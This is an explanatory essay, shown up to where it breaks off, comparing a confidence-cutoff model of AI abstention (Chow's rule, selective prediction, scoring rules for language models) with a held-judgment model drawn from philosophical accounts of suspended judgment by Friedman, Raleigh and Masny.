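# Should AI abstention be modelled as a held judgment or as a confidence cutoff?

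## What it means for an AI system to abstain, defer or escalate

Many AI systems can decline to answer. A program that sorts photographs of skin lesions into benign and malignant can return "uncertain" instead of either label. A chatbot can say that it does not know. An agent, a language model that carries out tasks with software tools, can stop and ask its user before deleting a database. Since at least 1970, engineers have studied when a machine should withhold an answer, and philosophers have asked for far longer when a person should suspend judgment.

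In the usual engineering account, a system answers only when its probability of being right is high enough. A rival account treats not answering as a judgment in its own right, which the system holds for reasons and over time, until some stated condition ends it. Comparing the two accounts first requires knowing which behaviour they describe.

### Three ways of not answering

A system abstains when it is asked a question and gives none of the available answers. This definition follows Schuster's *Abstaining Machine Learning* (2024), which treats a classifier as a device that picks answers from a fixed list. For "Is this tumour malignant or benign?" the list has two answers, and an abstaining classifier has a third possible output that is not on the list. The definition covers only outputs, so it leaves open whether anything inside the system resembles suspended judgment, the neutral state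 of someone who has considered a question and neither believes nor disbelieves an answer.

Deferral means passing the case to a particular human or model to answer instead, so its value depends on how good that human or model is. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026), a paper on ranking and triage systems, distinguishes deferring systems, which route the case to an expert, from abstaining ones, which often fall back on a default or withhold their intervention.

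A system escalates when it stops partway through a task and refers a decision to someone with more authority or information. It may continue once it has a reply. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), a governance model for agents, an agent escalates if a rule forbids the action outright, the action is irreversible, or the agent's reasoning leaves real doubt about whether the action is permissible. Under the irreversibility rule, an agent that is almost certain the user wants the database deleted would still have to ask.

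Papers use these terms loosely. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) uses "escalate" and "defer" for the same act. The agent benchmark *AgentAbstain* (2026) counts refusing, asking for clarification and withholding a critical action all as "abstention". For a patient, abstaining, deferring and escalating have different results. A program that answers "uncertain" leaves her without a diagnosis, whereas one that refers her to a doctor gets her a diagnosis but requires an appointment. If the program stops partway through booking her biopsy to consult the doctor, it has neither given up the case nor handed it over.

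### Refusals and hedges

A refusal to help with something harmful looks much like an abstention from outside, but a model that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent may know the answer. *Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, counts such refusals as abstention. Its framework scores a query and the draft response on whether the query is answerable, how confident the model is, and how well the exchange fits human values, and a zero on any one score means full abstention. This broad definition suits a survey of chatbots, but it would settle the comparison between the two accounts in advance, because any refusal of a harmful request would show that abstention is about more than probability.

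Language models only partly separate refusals due to missing knowledge from refusals for safety. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) built 213 sets of four matched prompts. Each set had one prompt about something fictional or unknowable, one about a real but sensitive target, and an answerable twin for each. The study measured how a model's activations shift between a refused prompt and its twin. Across six models, the shifts for the two kinds of refusal had similar directions, with a peak cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 means identical. However, a probe trained to recognise safety refusals also recognised knowledge refusals with 80 to 86% accuracy, while the reverse transfer reached only 58 to 63%, not far above guessing. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) also found partly shared directions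 in a comparison that included ambiguous questions.

Hedging is also different, because it expresses how confident a system is in an answer without withdrawing the answer. For example, "it is probably benign" still gives "benign" as the answer. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a training method that adds phrases of doubt to a model's assertions without changing their content.

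Benchmarks differ on whether a hedged answer counts as an abstention. *TRAPSBench* (2026), which tests models on physics questions about videos, counts a reply as an answer if it expresses doubt but then commits to a direction. *AbstentionBench* (2025) is looser, and a direct reply with enough caveats may pass as an abstention. The stricter rule is more useful here because a person who receives a hedged answer can still act on it. Hedges also don't reliably mark guesses. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% compared with 40.2%), but 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge.

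### Confidence, calibration, coverage and credence

Confidence is a system's probability that its answer is correct, however it is measured. For a classifier, it may be the number beside the top label. For a language model, researchers can ask for a percentage, or ask whether its answer is true and measure the probability it gives to "yes". Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, took both measurements from small open models and found a different problem with each. The stated percentages bunched near the top of the scale, and the probability of "yes" had to be corrected against graded answers before it could be used as the probability of being right.

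Calibration is the agreement between confidence and how often answers are correct. If a lesion classifier is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the answers it gives at 0.9 confidence are correct. Calibration is measured over many cases, so an average can hide large errors in particular groups. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred from the escalation behaviour of GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, that its estimate of its own accuracy averaged 80%, close to the true 78%. For particular groups of cases, the estimate ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

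Coverage is the share of cases that a system answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstained on 52% of the questions, so its coverage was 48%. It got 22% of all the questions right and 26% wrong. The older model, o4-mini, abstained on 1%, so its coverage was 99%. It got 24% right and 75% wrong. The older model got slightly more questions right overall, but the newer one was right on about 46% of the questions it answered, compared with about 24% for the older one.

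Philosophers call a thinker's degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1, a credence. A doctor can have a credence of 0.9 that a lesion is benign. The obvious machine counterpart is a classifier's confidence of 0.9, though we can measure that without assuming the classifier believes anything.

### The cutoff view and the held-judgment view

On the cutoff view, a system deciding whether to answer compares the probability *p* that its best answer is correct with a threshold *t*. It answers if *p* is above *t* and otherwise abstains. On this view, the comparison fully describes abstention, so nothing else about the case matters and the system need not retain anything afterwards.

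*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the research paper behind OpenAI's post, proposes test instructions under which the model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At *t* = 0.9, a mistake loses 9 points. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's equivalent rule for deferral, an agent should hand a decision to a human when its estimated probability of being right falls below 1 − *c*ₗ/*c*_w, where *c*ₗ is the cost of the human's labour and *c*_w the cost of a wrong action. If a mistake costs four times as much as the labour, the threshold is 75%.

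The threshold may move. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a junior model can hand its task to a more capable senior one, and with *n* steps left it should do so when its probability of success drops below

*q* − *γ*/*L* + *nκ*/*L*

where *q* is the senior model's chance of success, *γ* the cost of escalating, *L* the loss from failure and *κ* the cost of each further step. The threshold falls as the work nears its end, because less remains to pay for. None of this troubles the cutoff view, which lets costs set the threshold. But there has to be some limit. If the threshold could depend on anything at all, every pattern of answers and silences would fit the view and it would say nothing. So the threshold must come from the costs of answering rightly, answering wrongly and not answering, and one must be able to state those costs without first looking at what the system did.

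On the held-judgment view, abstention is a lasting state with its own reasons, review conditions and exit conditions. A review condition is an event or date that makes the system reconsider a question it has left open. An exit condition is what must hold for the question to be answered, handed over or dropped. In the clinic, for example, the system might record a case as unclassified because the photograph is out of focus, reconsider it when a new photograph arrives, label it if that photograph is sharp, and refer the patient if none arrives within a month.

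The view bundles three claims, which need separate names because they can be true separately.

*Independence* is the claim that abstention depends on more than the probabilities of the answers. *The Awareness Logic of Ambiguity (ALA)* (2026) comes close to stating this formally. It gives restraint its own variable, separate from confidence, so a highly confident judgment may call for strong restraint when the action is risky or irreversible. A defender of the cutoff view can reply that risk and irreversibility are losses, which the threshold already reflects. Both sides accept that losses matter alongside probabilities, so they disagree only about a stronger claim, that the right response can still vary when the probabilities and the losses from answering and not answering are all the same.

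*Persistence* is the claim that an abstention continues to exist between decisions. Suppose the classifier abstains on a photograph on Monday and is given the same photograph again on Thursday. On the cutoff view, it compares its confidence with the cutoff on each of those days, and no abstention exists in between. If persistence is true, the question stays open between the two days, and the system's later behavior depends on the question having been left open.

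*Conditions* is the claim that an abstention includes terms for how it will be reviewed and ended. *The Epistemic Suite* (2025), a method for examining the claims that AI systems produce, requires whoever suspends an examination to log the reason and any conditions for resuming. The suspension ends only when someone has dealt with the logged problem, so rephrasing the prompt is not enough to end it.

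In agent design, the "informed abstention" described in *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) probably comes closest to combining abstention, deferral and escalation. The agent pauses because a named precondition has failed, such as when an employee number or approval is missing, rather than because its confidence is low in general. The pause blocks the next action and leaves a record, and the agent then asks for clarification, makes one limited check or hands off to a human.

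Simpler systems can satisfy one of these claims without satisfying them all, so evidence for one is not evidence for the whole set. A check that blocks any payroll change without an employee number satisfies independence, since it applies however confident the agent is, but it may keep no record of having blocked anything. A queue that holds every lesion scored below 0.7 until Friday satisfies persistence, even though probability alone determines which cases it holds. A threshold classifier could print "return in three months" on every uncertain result, which attaches a review condition even if the classifier stores nothing.

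### Three readings of the question

The question of how abstention should be modelled can mean how existing systems work, what rational abstention is, or how engineers should build systems. People easily confuse these questions, and a good argument about one can be useless for answering another.

On the descriptive reading, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) supports the cutoff view for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It found that confidence predicted the model's abstention with an effect about ten times that of other factors such as question difficulty. Moon's experiment is evidence against the cutoff view for smaller models. Moon gave a scoring rule with an explicit threshold to twelve versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Adding a line that restricted the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from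 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. Without that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 5.5 percentage points. A system that compared a settled probability with the threshold would not abstain less at a higher threshold. Larger models may well differ, since Moon notes that four frontier models in an earlier case study did abstain more as the threshold rose.

None of this is evidence about what rational abstention is. At a threshold of 0.75, all twelve of Moon's models scored worse than a system that never answers, but failing to meet the cutoff rule's standard doesn't refute the rule. A proof about an ideal agent also doesn't show how actual models behave. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that their threshold minimises expected cost for a perfectly calibrated agent, yet they report overconfidence in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition that they tested.

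Design questions bring in considerations that the other two readings lack. Bioethics Today's *Computer Says* argues that clinical systems should make their uncertainty prominent, because this prompts doctors to deliberate and keeps human judgment in charge. That argument would hold even if the cutoff rule fully described rational abstention. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested their pauses on 144 simulated scenarios, where checks outside the model blocked 87.5 to 91% of hazardous actions and let 75 to 92% of authorised ones through. These results are a reason to build such checks, whatever one's view of abstention. Engineers can also impose a cutoff on a model that does not follow one, by using a separate program to compare its corrected confidence with the threshold. When Moon did this, the system could no longer answer a larger share of the questions as the threshold rose. But at a threshold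 of 0.75, a correction fitted to one set of quiz questions did worse on another set than never answering.

### A lesion and a test

A small case can test the two views. A clinic's classifier examines a photograph of a skin lesion and assigns a probability of 0.9 to benign and 0.1 to malignant. We assume these probabilities are well calibrated. A wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0, and referring the patient to a dermatologist has a loss of 0.2. Schuster uses the same two figures, 1 for a misclassified tumour and 0.2 for an unclassified one, to illustrate how a classifier can learn to abstain. A real clinic would treat a missed cancer as far worse than a false alarm, but giving both errors the same loss keeps the arithmetic simple.

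In one version of the case, a definitive test result arrives in three days, and waiting for it costs 0.03. In the other, no test is coming. The photograph, the 0.9 and the costs of error and referral are the same in both, so the versions differ only in what the clinic can expect to learn and the cost of waiting. If the clinic waits, it needs a way to keep the case open from day to day, and the arrival of the test result is an obvious condition for reviewing it. The dispute is over whether a rule built from probabilities and costs can handle all of this, or whether the clinic needs the system to hold a judgment.

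## Abstention as a cutoff on probability

The cutoff view grew out of work on machines that read characters. In 1957 C. K. Chow worked out when such a machine should reject a character instead of guessing, a result engineers call Chow's rule. His *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described how errors fall as rejections rise. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) still treats Chow's rule as the standard of optimal behaviour.

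### Deriving Chow's rule

Suppose that a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1, and abstaining costs *a* whatever the truth turns out to be. An answer with probability *p* will be wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so giving it has an expected cost of

1 × (1 − *p*) + 0 × *p* = 1 − *p*

The most probable answer makes this cost smallest, so the system can ignore the others. Abstaining costs *a* for certain. It is therefore cheaper to abstain when *a* < 1 − *p*, which is the same as

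*p* < 1 − *a*

The total loss over many cases is the sum of the losses in the single cases. So if nothing links one case to another, a system that takes the option with the lower loss every time also has the lowest possible average loss.

In the clinic, when no test is coming, a referral has a loss of 0.2, so the cutoff is 0.8. The classifier gives "benign" a probability of 0.9. Answering "benign" has an expected loss of 0.1, which is lower than the loss from a referral, so the system answers. At a probability of 0.75, the expected loss would be 0.25, and the system would refer the patient. If a referral had a loss of more than 0.5, the system would never refer anyone, because the more likely of two answers always has a probability of at least 0.5.

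Chow's rule depends only on whether the probability is above the cutoff. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that at an abstention cost of 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, since both are above 0.8. A classifier can therefore learn which side of the cutoff a case falls on without estimating the probability. A system with no stored confidence figure may still behave exactly as Chow's rule requires, so failing to find such a figure would not refute the cutoff view.

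### When one mistake is worse than the other

Suppose that missing a cancer carries a loss of 10, a false alarm a loss of 1 and abstaining a loss of 0.5, and let *q* be the probability of cancer. Saying "benign" then has an expected loss of 10*q*, and saying "malignant" has an expected loss of 1 − *q*. Abstaining has the lowest expected loss when *q* is between 0.05 and 0.5, so the system should abstain in that range, say "benign" below it and say "malignant" above it.

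| Probability of cancer | Cost of "benign" | Cost of "malignant" | Cost of abstaining | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.50 | "benign" |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 | abstain |
| 0.60 | 6.00 | 0.40 | 0.50 | "malignant" |

The lesion in the running example has a cancer probability of 0.1, so the system abstains under these costs, although the photograph and the probabilities have not changed. If it had to choose a label, it should choose "malignant", even though that label would be wrong nine times out of ten.

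The system abstains when it assigns a 94% probability to a lesion being benign, but answers when it assigns a 51% probability to a lesion being malignant. The consequences of errors and abstentions fully explain this pattern. They set a cutoff of 0.95 for "benign" and 0.5 for "malignant", and the clinic could have worked out both before seeing any photographs. Someone who saw only the system's probabilities and abstentions might wrongly conclude that something besides probability affects when it abstains, and that the independence claim is therefore true.

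Engineers can also get the two cutoffs from two points on a ROC curve, which plots the share of cancers a classifier catches against the share of harmless lesions it wrongly flags. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes this method and notes that it is theoretically equivalent to Chow's rule.

### Selective prediction and the risk-coverage curve

In selective prediction, a system answers some cases and abstains on the rest. Engineers judge it by both its coverage, which is the share of cases it answers, and its error rate on those cases. Raising the cutoff usually lowers the error rate, and it either reduces coverage or leaves it unchanged. A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate against coverage as the cutoff moves.

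In a hypothetical set of 100 lesions, the classifier's confidence in its best label is 0.98 for 40 lesions, 0.9 for 30, 0.75 for 20 and 0.6 for 10, and these figures are well calibrated. All errors again carry the same penalty, and the penalty for referral is 0.2.

| Cutoff | Lesions answered | Expected errors | Error rate among answers | Total cost, with referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | 12.8 | 12.8% | 12.8 |
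| 0.7 | 90 | 8.8 | 9.8% | 10.8 |
| 0.8 | 70 | 3.8 | 5.4% | 9.8 |
| 0.95 | 40 | 0.8 | 2.0% | 12.8 |

The curve shows the trade-offs between accuracy and referrals available to the clinic, and the best point on it depends on the costs of errors and referrals. Chow's cutoff of 0.8 gives the lowest total cost. A cutoff of 0.95 makes the answers much more accurate, but the total cost is as high as if the clinic never referred anyone.

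Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, wrote both the rejection rate and the error rate as functions of the cutoff *t*. Raising *t* very slightly rejects a few more cases, each with a 1 − *t* chance of being wrong, so the error rate falls by 1 − *t* times the increase in the rejection rate. Adding up these changes gives the error rate from the rejections alone, so an engineer can estimate errors without true labels. The formulas also limit how often a system can abstain. Every rejected case had at least a 1 − *t* chance of being wrong, so the rejection rate cannot exceed the no-abstention error rate divided by 1 − *t*. At a cutoff of 0.8, a classifier that would otherwise get 5% of all cases wrong can abstain on at most 25% of them.

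This arithmetic relies on calibration, but calibration alone is not enough to make a cutoff useful. Suppose that another classifier gives the same labels to the same 100 lesions but attaches a confidence of 0.872 to every one. It is right on 87.2% of them, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its score doesn't separate the easy lesions from the hard ones. At a cutoff of 0.8 it answers all 100, for a total penalty of 12.8, and at 0.9 it refers all 100, for a penalty of 20. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives the more extreme example of a model that always answers wrongly and always reports 0% confidence, and so has no calibration error.

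A confidence score with the wrong scale is a less serious fault than one that puts cases in the wrong order, because engineers can correct the scale, but not the order, by moving the cutoff. If a classifier reported exactly half of each correct confidence figure, it would be badly calibrated and a cutoff of 0.8 would refer everyone. But the lesions would still be in the right order, so lowering the cutoff to 0.4 would restore the best result in the table.

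### Confidence targets for language models

The scoring rule in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which takes away *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake, is Chow's rule written as exam marks. A model that answers with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Multiplying the expected score of answering by 1 − *t*, which is positive, leaves *p* − *t*. Answering therefore beats "I don't know", which scores 0, exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. In Chow's terms, the abstention cost *a* is 1 − *t*. The clinic's cutoff of 0.8 corresponds to a penalty of 4 points, and a target of 0.75 corresponds to a penalty of 3. The 2025 paper mistakenly prints 2 for the second penalty.

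Ordinary right-or-wrong grading sets *t* to zero. "I don't know" then scores the same as a mistake, so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, which has a language model grade replies to real user requests out of 10. Even there, an unhelpful "I don't know" may get 3 or 4, while a reply with factual errors may get 5 or 6.

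Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and some national exams use them. The newer proposal is to state the target in the question. If the penalty is hidden, the ranking depends on a number the models weren't given, because a harsher penalty favours models that abstain more. With a stated target, one model could be the best at every value of *t*, by guessing when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstaining when the penalty is high.

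Kalai and colleagues tested this in the 2026 version of their paper, published in *Nature*. They gave 4,326 short factual questions from SimpleQA to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with targets of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the target rose. But at 0.75 and 0.9 all four had negative scores, so a program that always said "I don't know" would have beaten them. The cutoff view is right that these models abstain more as the target rises, but they answered far too often for the stated targets.

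Another experiment tested a simple filter, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. With no scoring rule in the prompt, the filter lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who wanted a high leaderboard rank would leave it out. With a stated penalty of 1 point per mistake, the filter raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30.

A smaller comparison in the same paper shows how much a model's abstention can depend on the scoring rule. With no rule in the prompt, GPT-5-mini left 63.2% of the questions unanswered and got 16.0% right. When the prompt gave no credit for abstaining, it left 1.5% unanswered and got 21.8% right, but its wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. If its other answers stayed much the same, about 9% of the guesses it had been withholding were right, so withholding them was sensible at any target much above 0.1.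 A cutoff would produce this change, but so would simple obedience, because the prompt also told the model to make its best guess.

By 2026 evaluators had adopted only part of the proposal. Kalai and colleagues still described right-or-wrong grading as the norm, though the leaderboards they reviewed dated from mid-2025. They cite one newer measure, the "net score" in Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, which gives 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts 1 for a wrong one, equivalent to a fixed confidence threshold of 0.5. This discourages wild guesses but cannot show whether a model would become more careful if the stakes rose. Kalai and colleagues also concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so older tests that don't state one are closer to ordinary use.

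Researchers have also begun to train models to answer or abstain according to a confidence target stated in the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a method that teaches the model to make this decision itself, without an outside program to compare a confidence score with a threshold. According to the paper, the developers of an earlier method reported that their models failed to learn distinct behaviour for different targets.

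### The case for a cutoff

The best argument for Chow's rule is that no other rule has a lower expected loss when its assumptions hold. If a system answers one case and abstains on another with the same probabilities and losses, one of those responses has a higher expected loss than the alternative, unless answering and abstaining are tied. This counts against the independence claim, that the right response can vary when probabilities and losses do not. Anyone who accepts that claim must reject one of the assumptions or deny that expected loss is the right measure. Methods that start from other ideas can also lead to the same rule. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* considers systems that reject a case according to a ratio of two probability densities, and shows that for any abstention loss, one of these systems makes the same decisions as the optimal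 rule.

A cutoff is also easy to adjust. If dermatologists become scarce and the penalty for a referral rises to 0.3, the clinic lowers the cutoff from 0.8 to 0.7 without changing the classifier. Where nobody can calculate the right cutoff from the penalties, engineers can choose it by testing different values on cases with known answers. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Worlds*, set the cutoff for their abstention method this way, using 500 questions kept separate from the final test.

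Cutoffs make auditing simpler too. An auditor with the classifier's scores and the eventual biopsy results can look at the lesions that scored just above the 0.8 cutoff. If many more than one in five of those answers were wrong, the scores are too high or the cutoff is too low. An auditor of a language model does not need the scores. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes changing the stated target and comparing the model's accuracy and error rates at each value, a test it calls behavioural calibration. Systems that abstain for written reasons are harder to check this way, because a reason such as "the photograph is blurred" implies no particular error rate.

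### What the rule assumes

Chow's proof assumes a single decision, known costs, trustworthy probabilities and a true answer among the options.

The proof assigns abstaining a fixed penalty and doesn't model what happens afterwards. In the clinic, the 0.2 penalty has to cover everything that follows a referral, including the chance that the dermatologist is wrong. If a test result is due in three days, waiting becomes another option, and its value depends on what the clinic would do with each possible result. Comparing today's probability with a fixed penalty leaves that out, though a larger calculation based on probabilities might include it.

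The harm an error does is often unknown or disputed. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing an acronym does less harm than inventing a capacity limit for a lift, and that overstating such a limit is worse than making a small mistake while helping a student study. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* calls it impractical to match penalties to real harms, which vary with the problem, the application and the users, and accepts somewhat arbitrary targets instead. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* avoids estimating these harms by limiting how often the system may reject cases and seeking the best performance within those limits. A clinic could similarly decide that it can refer 30 patients in every 100. It would then need only a good ranking of patients, but whether it referred a particular patient would depend on who else came in that week. This would break the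 proof's requirement that cases be separate.

Chow's rule needs exact probabilities, which the same 2018 paper says are impossible to know in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of classifiers for satellite and aerial images, shows that the rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate cutoff for each class. This can help if, for example, the lesion classifier is overconfident only about "benign", so that answers it scores at 0.85 are right 75% of the time. A single cutoff of 0.8 accepts those answers, while raising the cutoff for "benign" alone rejects them without affecting the reliable "malignant" answers. Errors in the probabilities are a serious practical problem, but they hardly count against the cutoff view as an account of rational abstention, since in this example separate cutoffs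 have the same effect as one cutoff on corrected probabilities. For language models, the correction may have to be redone after each round of training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reprints measurements in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, and warns that models may lose this calibration afterwards.

The remaining assumption is that one of the available answers is true. If someone uploads a photograph of a coffee stain, a classifier with two labels must still divide a probability of 1 between "benign" and "malignant", and it may give 0.95 to one of them. Language models face the same difficulty with questions that have no answer. Wen and colleagues observe that most abstention methods for these models compare a confidence score with a threshold, but that confidence is a poor measure of whether a question can be answered.

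Nguyen and colleagues tested this weakness on 200 questions that the supplied passages could not answer. They chose questions on which a model's repeated answers agreed and a separate check also rated the evidence as sufficient. A system using a cutoff on the agreement between answers abstained on only 9% of them. The choice of questions made a low figure almost certain, so the result for their own method, which abstained on 71% of the same questions, is more informative. This method replaces the names in the question and passage with invented ones, asks again three times, and translates each answer back to the original names. It abstains unless at least two of the three answers match the original answer.

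One question asked what position the footballer Gareth Bale played in his final season, and the passage said only that he had spent much of his career as a winger. The model answered "winger" five times out of five. With invented names in place of Bale's, it found no information in two runs out of three, so the system abstained. Nguyen and colleagues' method is itself a cutoff, applied to a different score, so the result isn't evidence against thresholds. It does show that someone has to decide what counts as a correct answer before applying a cutoff to its probability. "Winger" may well be true, so if a correct answer is a true one, the model's high confidence could be justified and it should answer. If a correct answer is one that the passage supports, the probability is low and it should abstain.

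## What suspended judgment is

Chow's rule determines when to withhold an answer, and it requires no account of a thinker's state while the question stays open. The held-judgment view does require one, because it treats abstention as a state that lasts. Suspended judgment is the natural model, since philosophers usually list it beside belief and disbelief as a third attitude a person can take. But they disagree about what the attitude is, and a few deny that it is an attitude at all. The dispute matters because some accounts require far more of a thinker than others.

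### Rocks, numbers and interrupted thoughts

On the simplest account, a person suspends judgment about whether it will rain when she believes neither that it will nor that it won't. This condition is too easy to satisfy. *Why Suspend Judging?* (Friedman 2017) quotes Ralph Wedgwood's remark that "even rocks and numbers have that property". People also meet it for every question they have never considered. A medieval farmer had no belief about whether electrons have mass, but it would be odd to call him agnostic about it.

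Friedman argues that someone can consider a question and have no belief about the answer without suspending judgment. The considering may be brief and incomplete, and only accidentally connected to the lack of belief. In an example from her earlier work, a man starts thinking about a question at 15:00, but the plumber turns up, and by 15:07 the man is explaining what is wrong with his shower. He meets both conditions, but he has just dropped the question and doesn't seem to be suspending judgment.

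Guilielmo, in *Suspended Judgement Rebooted*, replies that the man stopped considering the question before he had finished. In Guilielmo's version of the repair, a person suspends judgment when she has completed an examination of the question, however brief, and lacks a belief as a direct result, because she could not reach a verdict that wasn't arbitrary. A pedestrian who sees a car coming, tries to judge whether it will stop and can't tell is suspending judgment, even if she has no opinion about the state of her evidence. Someone who examined a question five years ago and has since forgotten about it is not suspending judgment, because the old examination no longer explains why he lacks a belief.

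Friedman has given up her interruption example. In *suspension of judgment is a question-directed attitude* (Friedman, 2024), she holds that anyone wondering about a question is already suspending judgment about it, which contradicts her earlier conclusion about the interrupted man. This weakens the case against the repair but doesn't affect the argument about rocks.

Raleigh, in *Suspending is Believing*, describes someone who refuses to form any opinion on a question because she expects that thinking about it will bring on a panic attack. Her refusal isn't a neutral opinion. The example is a problem for accounts that add only a deliberate decision not to believe, but Guilielmo can answer that this person never finished examining the question. Raleigh also suggests that brain surgery could in principle make a person agnostic about something he had never considered. That would count against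 Guilielmo's account as well, but it depends on a guess about what such a patient would be like.

Most recent writers have concluded that suspending judgment involves some positive state. Some identify it with a middling credence, while Friedman, Raleigh, Masny and Wagner identify it with other states. Friedman raises a puzzle for all these views. Weak evidence is a good reason not to believe something, but a person can comply with that reason by having no attitude at all, so it is unclear why she should adopt one.

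### Friedman: a question on the agenda

Friedman argues that people suspend judgment in order to inquire. She takes the object of suspended judgment to be a question, whereas the object of a belief is a proposition, a claim that can be true or false. In English we can say that Alice suspends judgment about whether it will rain, or about who broke the vase, but not that she "suspends judgment that it will rain". Friedman admits that grammar alone can't decide the matter, and adds an argument about concepts. Someone who has never heard of sulphur can't consider whether the earth's core is made of it, but she can still suspend judgment about what the core is made of. Suspending judgment therefore can't consist in having an attitude to every possible answer.

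In *Why Suspend Judging?* Friedman goes further and argues that someone suspends judgment about a question if and only if they are inquiring into it. She uses "inquiring" broadly, to mean that the question is on the person's research agenda: they aim to answer it and are at least slightly alert to information that bears on it. A detective can therefore be inquiring into who committed a crime even while eating lunch. A rubbish collector who picks up the same items from the crime scene as the detective is not inquiring, because he isn't trying to find out who did it.

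Friedman supports the two halves of this claim separately. It seems wrong to inquire into a question while knowing the answer. She explains this by proposing that inquiry always involves suspended judgment, which conflicts with the belief that comes with knowledge. For the other half, she points to cases where suspending judgment and inquiring become inappropriate together. Once someone realises that Thomas Jefferson had no Ferrari, it makes no sense for them to investigate what colour it was or suspend judgment about it.

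Masny (2020), in *Friedman on suspended judgment*, doubts that these patterns require so tight a link. Intending to run a marathon in under an hour conflicts with knowing that the world record is over two hours, but nobody explains that conflict by saying that the intention contains a further attitude. Masny also argues that Friedman's reasoning proves too much. Curiosity and wondering would conflict with knowledge in the same way, so the same reasoning would show that anyone who has one of these attitudes has them all. His counterexample is a mildly depressed detective who investigates a bicycle theft conscientiously without being at all curious about who did it. These objections weaken Friedman's argument more than her conclusion, which could still be true if everyone who suspends judgment turns out to have some interest in the answer.

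### Raleigh: believing that one cannot yet tell

On Raleigh's account, a person who suspends judgment about a proposition believes that she can't yet tell from her evidence whether it is true. She must also neither believe nor disbelieve the proposition, and her reason for staying neutral must be that she thinks she can't tell. It isn't enough for that thought to cause her neutrality. If it gave her such a headache that she forgot the question, she would have no belief about the answer, but she wouldn't be suspending judgment.

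Raleigh argues for this from the fact that evidence can make suspending judgment irrational. If a forecaster has overwhelming evidence of rain, it is irrational for her to suspend judgment about whether it will rain. But she can hope for a dry day whatever the evidence, because hoping doesn't involve a view about how things are. If suspending judgment didn't involve such a view either, Raleigh thinks it would be a mystery why evidence could make it irrational. The belief that one can't tell whether it will rain is such a view, and overwhelming evidence of rain makes it unreasonable.

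Raleigh uses this to pose a dilemma for Friedman. If an inquiring attitude includes a belief that one doesn't yet have the answer, her account becomes a version of his. If it includes only an aim, evidence bears on the attitude no more directly than it bears on a hope. The dilemma has less force against someone like Guilielmo, because Raleigh grants that a plain lack of belief can be a rational or irrational response to evidence, so an account built on a lack of belief can explain what he wants explained.

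The usual objection to Raleigh's account is that it makes suspending judgment too sophisticated. Friedman has argued that very simple creatures can be curious or wonder about things, although they presumably can't form beliefs about what they know. Raleigh replies that we may call a toddler or a dog hesitant, but would hardly call either agnostic. Masny adds that psychologists haven't settled what simple creatures can represent. In one experiment he cites, 15-month-old infants looked longer when a person who should have had a false belief about an object's location searched for it in the right place. Some researchers take this as evidence that infants keep track of beliefs. But the experiment concerned other people's beliefs, and Raleigh's account requires beliefs about one's own evidence.

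Guilielmo's pedestrian is a harder case, because she is an adult who could certainly form the belief Raleigh requires, yet she doesn't seem to need it in the one second she has to decide whether to cross. Raleigh could say that the pedestrian has the belief without noticing it. But if the only sign of this belief is that she hasn't made up her mind about the car, it is hard to see what the belief adds.

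### Masny: an intention to judge

Masny builds on an earlier proposal by Crawford and sets three conditions for suspending judgment about a proposition. The person neither believes nor disbelieves it, she believes this about herself, and she intends to judge it either true or false.

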